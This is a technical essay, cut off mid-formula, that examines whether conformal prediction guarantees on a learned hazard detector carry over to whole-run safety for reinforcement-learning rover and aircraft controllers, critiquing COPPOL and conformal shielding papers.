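# Whether calibrated perception keeps a reinforcement-learning policy safe when the environment changes

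## What a perception guarantee and a safety guarantee each promise

An autonomous rover on open ground has to recognise where it must not go and choose a route. In many designs, two learned components do these jobs. A perception model, usually a neural network, marks the parts of a camera image that look hazardous. A policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, uses the marked image to steer. Engineers often train the policy by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives rewards for progress and penalties for trouble, so it comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards.

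Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for keeping a perception model's error rate at or below a chosen limit. Suppose a rover's perception model is proven to miss hazards at no more than a chosen rate. Is the rover safe, and does the proof still hold when it drives onto a different plain or at dusk? The answers matter in practice because researchers already build such systems. *Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) presents COPPOL, which combines a calibrated hazard detector with a learned policy.

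### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any model, good or bad. Practitioners mostly use split conformal prediction, which trains the model on one part of the data and sets the error threshold on another.

For simplicity, suppose the rover's model labels the ground directly ahead in each image as clear, rock or water. Let X be the image, Y the true label and α the error rate the engineers will tolerate. The procedure is as follows.

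1. Set aside N labelled images and train the model on other data. The N images are the calibration set.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a label fits an image badly. In their tutorial, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use one minus the probability that the model gives to the label.
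3. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration image and sort the N scores.
4. Take the ⌈(N+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
5. For a new image, put into the prediction set C(X) every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With N = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the prediction set includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. For a new image, the model might give clear a probability of 0.6, water 0.35 and rock 0.05. Its best single guess is then "clear", but the prediction set is {clear, water}, which is a good reason to slow down.

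If the new image is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, using the 90th smallest old score as the cutoff gives the set a 90% chance of containing the true label, ignoring ties. The new image's true-label score brings the total to 100 scores, and it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places. In the lowest 90 places, it is no higher than the cutoff, so the true label is in the set.

This argument does not require the model to be accurate. A poor model produces high scores, which raise the threshold and make the sets so large that they rule out very little. Too little data has the same effect. With eight calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold should be the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight. By convention it is then infinite, and every set contains every label. Such sets are valid, but a rover that treated every possible hazard as real would never move.

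Here, "of the same kind" means exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable items all have the same distribution, but they may depend on one another. For the rover, exchangeability means that if someone shuffled the 99 calibration images together with the new one, their statistical properties would not help anyone identify the new one.

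### What the probability averages over

Under exchangeability, split conformal prediction satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The left-hand side is the coverage, the probability that the set contains the truth. This probability is taken over random draws of both the new image and the calibration set, so the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. That is weaker than a 90% guarantee for the rover's next image given the threshold the engineers have installed.

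The engineers collected only one calibration set. With that set fixed, the coverage is a particular number, possibly below 90%. If the images are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is not enough) and the scores have no ties, the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the exact distribution of that number. For N = 99 and α = 0.1, it is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. About 6 calibration sets in 100 would leave the rover with coverage below 85%, and the engineers could not detect this from the procedure itself. More data narrows the spread, and with 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%. Engineers who want more than an average guarantee can also use a stricter α, chosen so that coverage falls below the target for only a small, stated share of calibration sets.

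Averaging over new images can also hide consistent failures on one kind of image. This average is called marginal coverage because it includes all cases, easy and hard. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with two groups of people that also applies to terrain. Suppose nine in ten of a rover's images show sunlit ground and one in ten shows shaded ground. If the prediction sets always contain the truth in sunlight and never in shade, marginal coverage is still the promised 90%.

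The stronger property, conditional coverage, would require 90% coverage for each possible input. When inputs fall into a few known groups, engineers can get 90% coverage in each group by calibrating the groups separately, given enough labelled images in each. For inputs as varied as camera images, no method can guarantee conditional coverage without further assumptions. In practice, engineers therefore need to measure how uneven the coverage is, which is the subject of *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025).

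### Bounding a loss instead of an error

Conformal risk control, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), bounds an expected loss: E[loss] ≤ α. This suits a hazard map, which has thousands of pixels and can't usefully be held to the standard that every pixel is right. The loss can be the share of true hazard pixels that the map misses. The model gives each pixel a hazard probability, and the map marks every pixel at or above 1 − λ, so a larger λ marks more ground. The method picks the smallest λ for which N/(N+1) times the average calibration loss, plus B/(N+1), is at most α, where B is the largest possible loss, in this case 1. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the average share missed on those images must not exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. The small extra margin has the same role as the "+1" in the ranking argument, and if the loss is 1 for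 a wrong set and 0 for a right one, the method reduces to split conformal prediction. In a test on medical images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and α = 0.1, the mean share of polyp pixels missed over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987. The standard proof needs a loss that never rises as λ grows, which holds for missed pixels. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that this condition matters because it makes the algorithm stable, and the bound follows from that stability. Here too the bound is on an average, so with α = 0.1 a detector can meet it by missing a tenth of the hazard in every image or by missing the entire hazard in one image out of ten.

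### A guarantee about a run

Describing safety requires different terms, because the rover moves. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards.

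In this model, the policy observes the true state, but a real rover has only its camera images. The depth of the dark ground ahead is part of the state, yet ankle-deep and bottomless ground may look the same in the image. This is partial observability: each state produces an observation with some probability, several states can produce the same one, and the policy has to act on the observations. Bethell and colleagues point out that standard safe reinforcement learning methods assume that the observations capture all relevant hazards. A component that blocks every step into a known hazard will not stop the rover from entering a lake that the perception model has labelled as land.

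A safety guarantee can now take the form

P(violation within T steps) ≤ δ.

A violation occurs when the rover enters a state that is actually unsafe, whatever the perception model reported. With T = 500 and δ = 0.01, the probability of any violation in the first 500 steps of a run must be at most 1%. This probability accounts for everything that can vary in a run: the starting point, the terrain, wheel slip, camera noise and any randomness in the policy.

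| | Perception guarantee | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α | P(violation within T steps) ≤ δ |
| Event | The prediction set for one image contains the true label | The rover enters a truly unsafe state at least once in a run |
| What varies | The calibration set and one new image | Start, terrain, motion, sensing and actions over the whole run |
| Role of the policy | None, so long as the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images | It affects every step |

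Neither guarantee implies the other. A rover parked on firm ground with a broken camera is safe but has no useful perception. A rover with flawless labels can still slide down a bank, or drive through water it has correctly identified if the reward for arriving outweighs the penalty for getting wet. When perception does fail, the outcome depends on where the error is. Missing a pool on the planned path may end the mission, while missing the same pool behind the rover does no harm, yet both errors add equally to the error rate α.

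A perception guarantee is easily confused with a safety guarantee. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) train a policy to control the throttle of a simulated F-16. The safety requirement is that airspeed stay within 5% of its target throughout the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run, or about a hundred consecutive steps. The conformal guarantee covers only the error of a speed prediction one step ahead, at a level of 70%. A shield, which replaces actions judged unsafe before they take effect, uses those predictions to choose the throttle setting. Beirami and Islam write that this ensures the requirement with the targeted coverage, but that does not follow from calibration that bounds a single step. The shield must also choose a setting when none passes its check. Their count of whole runs is better evidence of safety. In the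 hardest test, which added disturbances and tightened the requirement to within 2% of the target over the last 5 seconds, the shielded aircraft met it in 95% of 20 runs, compared with 60% for the policy alone. These rates measure safety, though on a small sample, and are not derived from the 70% guarantee.

### Two ways for the images to change

Everything on the perception side rests on exchangeability, and a rover can lose it in two ways that call for different remedies.

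New terrain, a lower sun or dust on the lens can cause an environment shift. The rover's own choices can also change the images its camera records, which is called a policy-induced shift. For example, an engineer might gather the calibration images by driving along a level track, while the trained policy takes short cuts across the slopes. The camera then records mostly slopes, even though the site and the light are the same. Retraining the policy changes the mix of images again. Calibrating at more sites does not by itself fix this, because the calibration has to hold for the images that this particular policy will produce.

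Some environment shifts change only how often different inputs appear. On a stonier plain, images of rocks become more common, but a given image still means what it meant before. In this case, called covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. Other shifts change the distribution of Y given X. For example, a dark patch at the calibration site was a boulder's shadow, but an identical-looking patch at the new site is standing water.

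Both kinds of change can ruin coverage. The rover that is always right in sunlight and never in shade loses all of its coverage in a shaded valley, even though the relation between image and ground is the same there. Conditional coverage would protect against that case, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook, because sets that are reliable for every input stay reliable however the mix of inputs changes. It would not help with the water, because the sets would be reliable for a relation between image and ground that no longer holds.

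The two kinds of change also require different information to repair. Under covariate shift, the correction depends only on how much more or less common each kind of image has become, which engineers can in principle estimate from unlabelled images of the new site. If the meaning of the images has changed, unlabelled images are not enough. They might show that dark patches are as common as before, but someone would still have to check the site to learn that the patches are now wet.

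## One complete system, from satellite image to learned policy

COPPOL combines a calibrated hazard map with a learned policy, so it is a good example for studying how far a perception guarantee extends. It plans a rover's routes from a satellite image of the surrounding ground. A neural network scores every pixel for hazard, a calibration step turns the scores into a map, and a reinforcement-learning policy learns to navigate that map. The single image covers the whole area and stays the same while the rover moves.

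### From pixels to a calibrated mask

The network is a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the image step by step to pick up broad patterns, its second half expands the result back to full size, and links between the halves carry fine detail across. Bethell and colleagues train it on images with labelled hazards. For each pixel (i, j) of an image x, the trained network outputs a probability p_ij(x) that the ground there is hazardous.

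A plain U-Net turns these probabilities into a yes-or-no map, or mask, with a cutoff that the engineers pick in advance. COPPOL sets the cutoff by conformal risk control. In symbols, the mask for a given λ between 0 and 1 is

C_λ(x) = {(i, j) : p_ij(x) ≥ 1 − λ}.

With H for the set of truly hazardous pixels, the loss is the share of H that the mask misses:

L(λ) = 1 − |H ∩ C_λ(x)| / |H|.

An image without hazards has a loss of zero. With R̂(λ) for the average loss over the N calibration images, the rule for choosing λ becomes

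λ̂ = the smallest λ for which N/(N+1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(N+1) ≤ α.

The engineers fix λ̂ and use it for every later image. If a new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its expected loss obeys

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues begin their proof by supposing that the engineers know the new image's loss at every λ. The engineers could then pick the smallest λ at which the average loss over all N+1 images is at most α. Under exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the N+1, so its expected loss at that λ is also at most α. In practice the engineers don't know the new loss, so the rule uses the worst possible value, 1, which gives the term 1/(N+1). This can only raise λ, and a larger λ never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

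COPPOL proves only one inequality, which bounds the share of hazard pixels missed, averaged over images. Bethell and colleagues write about bringing safety guarantees into navigation, but no theorem in the paper bounds the probability of a violation or involves the policy.

The average loss can also make the detector look better than it is. Because the loss counts area, a mask that covers a 980-pixel lake but misses a 20-pixel pit beside it has a loss of only 2%, however deep the pit is. Images without hazards lower the average further. If half of all images show clear ground, an average loss of 10% can mean an average loss of 20% in the images that contain hazards.

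### What the policy learns from the mask

The policy moves the rover one pixel at a time, up, down, left or right, until it reaches the goal or runs out of steps. In one version, the policy receives the image with the mask drawn on top. All but one of the experiments use the other version, in which the policy receives a short list of numbers: the offset to the goal, the distance to the nearest predicted hazard, a flag for whether the rover is inside a predicted hazard, and four flags for which moves are legal.

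Every step earns a reward. "Closer" here refers to the number of horizontal and vertical steps left to the goal.

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Onto an unmarked pixel, closer to the goal | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Onto an unmarked pixel, farther from the goal | −1 − 0.05 = −1.05 |
| Onto a marked pixel, in any direction | −1 − 0.05 = −1.05 |
| Arrival at the goal, if it is unmarked | an extra 50 |

No reward in this table depends on the true hazards. If the mask misses a pool, a step into it that brings the rover closer to the goal earns 0.95, the same as a safe step toward the goal. Training therefore cannot correct a perception error, and the policy will learn to drive through the missed pool if it lies on a convenient route.

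A small map shows how much damage one gap in the water mask can do. A stream one pixel wide runs across the map, with a dry crossing at the far right. The rover starts at S and has to reach G. Water that the mask marks is shown as #, water that it misses as o, and dry ground as a dot.

```
.........S...........
.....................
#########o##########.
.....................
.........G...........
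```

The mask includes 19 of the stream's 20 pixels, or 95%, which is better than the 90% average that the bound requires at α = 0.1. The straight route takes four steps and appears to cross only dry ground, so it earns 4 × 0.95 + 50 = 53.8. The route over the dry crossing takes eleven steps away from the goal and fifteen towards it and earns 52.7, so the best policy for this reward always takes the straight route into the water.

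With a perfect mask, the straight route would include one marked pixel and earn 51.8, so the best policy would take the dry crossing. Missing that single pixel changes the best policy from one that always stays dry to one that never does. The bound counts the pixel as one twentieth of the hazard, but it is the only gap in the marked pixels, and a system that searches for the highest-reward route will tend to find it.

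This example is a worst case, and missed pixels often lie elsewhere. If the network finds the middle of a crater but misses its edge, a larger mask extends further outwards and gives the rover more room. Bethell and colleagues rely on this plausible mechanism, but it depends on where the missed pixels are, which the bound does not restrict.

### A penalty is a price

Suppose now that the mask is perfect. The reward still does not forbid the rover to enter a hazard.

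Driving through k marked pixels on an otherwise direct route replaces k rewards of 0.95 with k rewards of −1.05, which lowers the total reward by 2k. A detour of 2m extra steps has m steps away from the goal, at −1.05 each, and m steps to make up for them, at 0.95 each, so it lowers the total reward by 0.1m. Without discounting, crossing the hazard is therefore better when 0.1m > 2k, or m > 20k. For a hazard one pixel wide, this means any detour of more than 40 extra steps.

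The penalty for driving through marked pixels is large enough to make going around a compact crater the better choice. Going around a square hazard k pixels wide takes about k extra steps even from the middle of its side, which adds a penalty of about 0.05k, compared with 2k for driving through. But the penalty for going around a long, thin hazard can be larger than the penalty for crossing it. If a stream is 3 pixels wide and the nearest ford is 100 pixels away in the wrong direction, the penalty is 6 for driving through the water and 10 for using the ford. Where no unmarked route exists, the goal bonus of 50 is enough to offset the penalty for at least 47 marked pixels.

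Discounting can make crossing far more attractive, because a detour's steps away from the goal come first and the bonus arrives later. The paper gives no value for the discount factor, so this example uses 0.99, a common choice. The rover stands in front of a marked line one pixel thick, with 50 steps to go. Crossing immediately is worth about 66.1 in discounted reward, a detour with two extra steps 66.6, and a detour with four extra steps 65.2. The best policy would therefore cross the hazard to avoid a detour of four extra steps, whereas without discounting it would accept a detour of nearly forty.

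A bigger penalty could close this gap. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe. Its size depends on the rewards, the discount rate and the longest time that can pass before failure, and it can become extremely large when future rewards are heavily discounted. For COPPOL without discounting, if an unmarked route always exists and never needs more than 1,000 extra steps, the penalty for each marked pixel has to be more than 50 instead of 2. Even then, the guarantee applies only to an optimal policy, which training may not find, and only to the hazards that the mask shows.

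Whether to use a penalty or a constraint depends on the hazard. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, concedes that a penalty may be the more natural choice for something engineers only want to discourage, such as driving over rough ground that wears out the wheels. Driving into a lake must be ruled out, and *Position* objects to treating such a non-negotiable requirement as a fixed trade-off. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) enforce such requirements with a shield, which removes actions from the policy's choice instead of penalizing them.

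### What the hazard maps found

Bethell and colleagues tested COPPOL on two satellite datasets. DeepMoon contains elevation maps of lunar craters, and YTU-WaterNet contains images of land and water. They compared a plain U-Net, a U-Net with Monte Carlo dropout, and two versions of COPPOL. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results. One version of COPPOL uses conformal risk control as described above, and the other uses MC-CP, which combines dropout with conformal prediction. In the table, "found" is the share of true hazard pixels that the mask marks, which the paper calls coverage, and "correct" is the share of marked pixels that are truly hazardous, usually called precision. All figures are averages over five runs.

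| Method | Craters: found | Craters: correct | Water: found | Water: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain U-Net | 10.4% | 44.6% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| U-Net with dropout | 6.2% | 48.3% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| COPPOL, conformal risk control | 43.0% | 26.6% | 98.7% | 86.0% |
| COPPOL, MC-CP | 69.3% | 25.7% | 99.7% | 72.9% |

Conformal risk control finds many more of the craters by lowering the cutoff, without making the network any better at recognising them. Dividing the share found by the share correct shows roughly how much ground each method marks. The plain U-Net marks an area about a quarter the size of the true hazard area, conformal risk control about 1.6 times the true area, and MC-CP about 2.7 times. An engineer could also have found more craters by lowering the plain U-Net's cutoff by hand. Calibration adds a rule for choosing the cutoff and a bound on the result. Bethell and colleagues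 did not compare masks of equal size, a comparison that would show whether calibration adds anything else.

The differences are smaller when measured by crater instead of by pixel. The plain U-Net finds 60% of the craters, conformal risk control 72% and MC-CP 80%, so even the most cautious version misses one crater in five. The plain U-Net's 60% is ordinary for this dataset. In *Lunar Crater Identification via Deep Learning*, Silburt, Ali-Dib and colleagues (2018), who created DeepMoon, found 57% of the catalogued craters per image with a similar network, and reached 92% only after combining many overlapping images at different scales.

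The labels explain part of the gap between pixels and craters. Silburt and colleagues drew each crater as a ring one pixel thick. If Bethell and colleagues kept these rings, as their remarks about crater rims suggest, a predicted ring that is one pixel too wide overlaps almost none of the true ring. The crater floor would also count as safe ground, and driving straight through a perfectly marked crater of any size would incur a penalty of only about 4, for crossing the rim twice. The catalogue behind the labels is also incomplete. Silburt and colleagues cite an estimate that the part covering craters wider than 20 km is missing 12% of its entries, and they expect the part for smaller craters to be no better. These tests count a rover in an uncatalogued crater as safe, and a mask that correctly marks such a crater loses precision.

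### Why the figures cannot confirm the bound

Bethell and colleagues don't give a value for α, so the results can't be checked against E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α. They also don't state the number of calibration images.

On the craters, conformal risk control misses 57% of the hazard pixels on average. This agrees with the bound only if α was about 0.57 or higher, a strange target for a safety system. If α was 0.1, either the calibration and test images were not exchangeable or the software did not follow the formula. On the water images, the method misses only 1.3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that the expected loss is at least α − 2/(N+1) when images are independent and losses change smoothly with λ. With 1,000 calibration images, a loss of 1.3% would mean α was about 0.015 or less. Under those conditions, the same α cannot have produced both results. The published averages may pool pixels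 from different images, which would change these estimates somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.015.

MC-CP, the version with the best figures, has the weakest justification for the bound. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification Using Conformalised Monte Carlo Prediction* (Bethell, Gerasimou and Calinescu, 2023) defines MC-CP for classification and numerical predictions but gives no procedure for masks. In its algorithm for images, the threshold appears to come from the plain network's scores, while predictions for new images use the average over many dropout passes. The conformal argument depends on scoring calibration images and new images in the same way, because otherwise a new image can't be treated as one more member of the ranked group. MC-CP may still work well in practice, but the 69.3% and 99.7% in the table are measurements, and the COPPOL paper does not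 show how the bound would apply to them.

### What the policies did

For each dataset, Bethell and colleagues trained policies on four maps, which they call environments. All methods reached an average reward of about 200 and a success rate near 100% after roughly 40,000 training steps. Success means arriving at the goal, whatever the rover drives through on the way.

The methods differ on the safety measures, which use the true hazards. On the third lunar map, the policies with a plain or dropout U-Net stayed about 6 pixels from the nearest crater on average, compared with about 8 for the two versions of COPPOL. The plain and dropout policies spent around a third of their training time inside true hazards, and the share fell to a fifth with conformal risk control. The paper reports about 0.075% for MC-CP, which may be a mistake for a fraction of 0.075, or 7.5%. A figure close to zero would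 be surprising because policies try many poor moves early in training, and the abstract claims only about a 50% reduction in violations.

On the maps tested, policies trained with larger masks kept farther from true hazards and still reached the goal. The reward was a poor measure of safety. A policy that spent a third of its time in craters received as much reward as the others, because the reward counts only the craters on that policy's own mask. On the water maps, the safety gain was sometimes small. On one of them, the plain U-Net already kept the rover out of the water almost completely, and COPPOL mainly increased the rover's distance from it.

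All of these figures come from training. Time in hazards is a share of training time, which mixes early exploration with the finished policy's behaviour. Bethell and colleagues never report testing a frozen policy on a new map. If the goal stays in the same place, the offset to the goal practically gives the policy its position, so it can memorise which way to turn at each point. It could then do very well in these tests and fail on the next map, even with a perfect mask.

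Training on a single map also means that every practice run uses the same perception mask, with the same gaps. The bound applies to an average over many images, so 40,000 steps on one image provide very little evidence about it.

### The claim of robustness to shift

In the abstract in the conference record, Bethell and colleagues write that COPPOL "remains robust to distributional shift", which they describe as preserving both safety and efficiency. The evidence is one experiment on the first lunar map. At every step, they added normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to four of the policy's inputs, all distances, such as those to the goal and to the nearest predicted hazard.

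The satellite image, the network's scores, λ̂ and the mask all stayed the same, and the flag that tells the policy whether it is inside a predicted hazard remained exact. Because the perception system received no new input, the experiment cannot show whether the calibration holds on different ground or in different light. The noise was hardly a shift for the policy either, since the paper's description of how the policies behaved as training went on indicates that they learned with the noise present from the start.

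The experiment does test imprecise distance readings. Bethell and colleagues report that the policies with plain and dropout masks drifted towards the crater rims and varied widely between runs, while the MC-CP policy kept the greatest distance and varied little. Conformal risk control did nearly as well. The researchers argue that the extra margin around each hazard absorbs the errors, which makes sense. If the distances are in pixels, an error of 1 is much more serious for a rover skirting the rim than for one that stays 8 pixels away. The result supports using generous margins when a rover's position is uncertain, at least on this map, though a hand-drawn margin of the same width might have worked just as well.

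DeepMoon could not have been used to test a change in lighting, because Silburt and colleagues chose elevation maps, where the direction of sunlight does not affect how a crater appears. A test on different terrain would have been possible. They ran their Moon-trained network without adjustment on elevation maps of Mercury, which has different gravity, surface material and impact history. They had no crater catalogue to score it against there, but when they inspected a sample by eye, almost all of the detections looked like real craters. That check covers false alarms but not how many craters the network missed, which is what COPPOL's bound is about.

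## From one image to a whole run

Even if the terrain, the light and the policy stay the same after calibration, a rover whose prediction sets contain the truth for 95% of images takes hundreds of images in a run, and one set that misses the truth at a critical moment can send it into a lake. Coverage can still lead to a safety guarantee for the whole run if two premises hold.

- **Perception premise:** with probability at least 1 − ε, the prediction sets contain the truth at every step of the run.
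- **Control premise:** in every run where the sets are correct throughout, the controller keeps the rover out of unsafe states.

Together, the control and perception premises imply P(violation) ≤ ε. The control premise implies that a violation can happen only in a run with at least one wrong set, and the perception premise implies that such runs have a probability of at most ε.

"Controller" here means everything between the prediction sets and the wheels, including the policy and any shield. The control premise rarely holds with certainty, because wheels slip and gusts push vehicles sideways. If violations still occur in a fraction η of runs with correct sets, the bound becomes ε + η.

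Training a policy only with penalties does not establish the control premise, which must hold on every run where the sets are correct. Training optimizes average reward, and under COPPOL's reward the best policy sometimes crosses a marked hazard to avoid a detour. A policy that never entered a marked hazard in training is more reassuring, but that record covers only the situations it encountered. Engineers can establish the premise by putting a shield between the policy and the wheels, or by proving what a fixed controller does under every perception error up to a given size.

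### The price of being right at every step

The simplest route to the perception premise is the union bound, which adds up the chances of error at each step:

P(at least one wrong set in T steps) ≤ Tα.

To keep this below 5% over 1,000 steps, α has to be 0.00005. Split conformal prediction gives a finite threshold only if (N+1)α is at least 1, so the engineers need at least 19,999 calibration points. With exactly that many, the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set, so a single mislabelled image can determine it.

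A calibration set with one image from a random step of each of 19,999 separate runs would work. Twenty runs of 1,000 images each would provide 20,000 images, but exchangeability would fail because images from one run show much the same ground, so they resemble one another more than they resemble an image from a new run.

The union bound also allows for the worst case in how errors are spread across runs. With α = 1% and T = 1,000, a run contains ten wrong sets on average. If every run contains exactly ten, no run is free of error. But if one run in a hundred is wrong at every step and contains all the errors, the other 99% of runs are free of error, and coverage per image is still 99%. Real errors tend to cluster, because consecutive images show the same puddle, but coverage per image doesn't measure how much. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based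 Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, consider the union bound over time steps too conservative for practical use on long runs.

In *Probabilistically-Safe Bipedal Navigation over Uncertain Terrain via Conformal Prediction and Contraction Analysis*, Muenprasitivej, Zhao and Chou (2025) multiply per-step probabilities to cover a whole run of a simulated two-legged robot called Digit. They estimate a height map from scattered measurements and use split conformal prediction to put a margin around each estimated height. Under their theory, if the true height lies within the margin, the robot's centre of mass stays inside a "tube" around the planned motion for that step. At 99.5% per step, they calculate 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, for 20 steps. They justify the multiplication by saying that the steps are independent because the robot measures its foot height again after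 each one.

Multiplying the per-step probabilities requires each step to succeed with probability 99.5% given that all earlier steps succeeded, which marginal coverage does not guarantee. Suppose every 20-step run crosses exactly one shaded patch, at a random step, and the prediction set is wrong there and right everywhere else. Coverage at each step is 95%, so multiplying gives a 36% chance of an error-free run, but the actual chance is zero. The robot can measure its foot height to find where it is standing now, but the map's errors at neighbouring points are still correlated because the map fills in the gaps between the same measurements.

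For Digit, multiplying the per-step coverages barely improves on the union bound. That bound gives 1 − 20 × 0.005 = 90% without assuming independence, provided each step really has 99.5% coverage.

On the two terrains with a 99.5% target, the robot stayed in the tube on only 93.6% and 92.4% of steps. If steps were independent, its chance of staying in the tube for 20 steps in a row would be about 27% and 21%. Muenprasitivej and colleagues stress that leaving the tube is not the same as falling, so these figures don't measure how often the robot fell.

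On a larger, hilly terrain with an 85% target, the true height lay within the conformal margin on 85.9% of steps, but the robot stayed in the tube on only 77.5%. These results help to show that the shortfall came from control, since perception met its target. The tube comes from a simplified model of the robot, and Muenprasitivej and colleagues chose not to widen it to allow for the difference between that model and the full machine.

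### A shield that allows for every state in the set

Scarbro and colleagues try to secure the control premise with a shield. They model the system with a finite number of states and assume that its transition probabilities are known. For each state s and action a, they compute σ(s, a), the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next n steps if the system takes a in s and then follows the policy that minimizes this risk. With perfect perception, the shield would allow an action only if σ(s, a) ≤ λ, where λ is a risk limit unrelated to the λ that sets COPPOL's mask.

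Conformal prediction uses the camera image to produce a set of candidates for the state s. The conformal shield allows an action only if the perfect-perception shield would allow it in every state in that set. For example, if an aircraft on a taxiway may be either on the centreline or far to the left, the shield blocks "turn left" because it would be unsafe from the far left, even though it would be safe from the centreline.

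The first version of the paper, from June 2025, includes a local safety theorem. For any action a that the shield allows, Scarbro and colleagues state that

P(σ(s, a) ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

If the prediction set contains the true state, an allowed action is also allowed in the true state, so its risk is at most λ. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, so this risk bound holds with at least that probability.

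The theorem is much weaker than it looks because the definition of σ assumes perfect perception from the next step on. It concerns an action after which a pilot who could see perfectly would probably stay safe, but the real system has to take its next step with the same fallible camera. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the setting as optimistic.

The proof also does not make clear what the probability averages over. The theorem is stated for every state, but marginal coverage holds only on average across images. That average includes images on which the shield blocks every action, so the error rate can be higher on the images where the system acts. Suppose coverage is 99% and the shield blocks every action on 80% of images. If all the errors fall among the other 20%, the set is wrong on 5% of the images on which the system acts.

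Scarbro and colleagues removed the local theorem from the revised version. They now say they would like to guarantee the inequality, but don't claim to, because their calibration data come from a system that acts at random without the shield. They suggest collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating, but leave studying this procedure to future work.

Both versions prove a bound for a whole run, but only for perfect perception. If the start is safe and the system never runs out of allowed actions, then over n′ steps

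P(violation) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

Multiplication is valid here because the limit λ applies in every state, whatever happened before. But the resulting bound is weak. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, it is 95.8%, which allows a violation in almost every run. Each new action can add a risk of up to λ, and planning further ahead does not change the formula. A bound of 5% over 30 steps would require λ of about 0.0017, while the experiments used 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

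In those experiments, an aircraft, represented by a small simulated robot, had to follow the centreline of a taxiway. The researchers collected 5,500 camera images at random positions and used 15% of them for calibration. The network had to recognise 15 states, each combining one of five sideways positions with one of three headings. The aircraft could go left, right or straight, with a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator would alter the result.

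The researchers measured how often each true state led to each prediction set, put these frequencies into a model of the aircraft, and had a program calculate the outcomes for runs of up to 30 steps. They did not drive the aircraft through complete runs. In the model, the prediction set at each step depends only on the current state, so the model does not account for a shadow that misleads the camera for ten images in a row.

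Raising coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger and failures rarer, but more often no action was safe for every state in the set. When that happens, the model counts the aircraft as stuck and ends the run. At 95% coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than a baseline that used only the network's best estimate. At the higher levels it completed fewer than the baseline, and part of the drop in failures came from runs that stopped before they could fail. Stopping may be acceptable for a rover on firm ground, but an aircraft in flight can't do it.

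### Using the history of observations

Looking at one image at a time wastes the information in earlier images. If the aircraft was on the centreline a moment ago, it can't now be at the edge of the taxiway, even if the latest image seems to show it there. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) builds a shield that uses this history. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process.

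Instead of a prediction set, the shield uses Z(o | s), the probability that the perception system outputs o when the true state is s. Engineers can only estimate these probabilities, so Scarbro and Mangal compute a confidence interval for each. If the network correctly labels 45 of 50 images of a state, for example, the standard 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 78% to 97%. The guarantee requires every interval to contain the true probability. With 16 states and 16 possible outputs there are 256 intervals, so by the union bound again, 95% confidence in all of them together requires about 99.98% confidence in each.

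At each step the shield updates its belief, meaning the probability of each state given everything observed so far. Because Z is known only within intervals, the result is a range of beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal give an example with two states and no movement. The probability of state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The system then outputs o, which has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 is

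0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 is therefore safe with a probability of at least 0.54. The shield compares this worst case with a threshold β, so it allows the action at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6.

Unlike the conformal shield, this one has a proven guarantee for a whole run with imperfect perception. With a chosen confidence over the draw of the labelled data,

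P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H,

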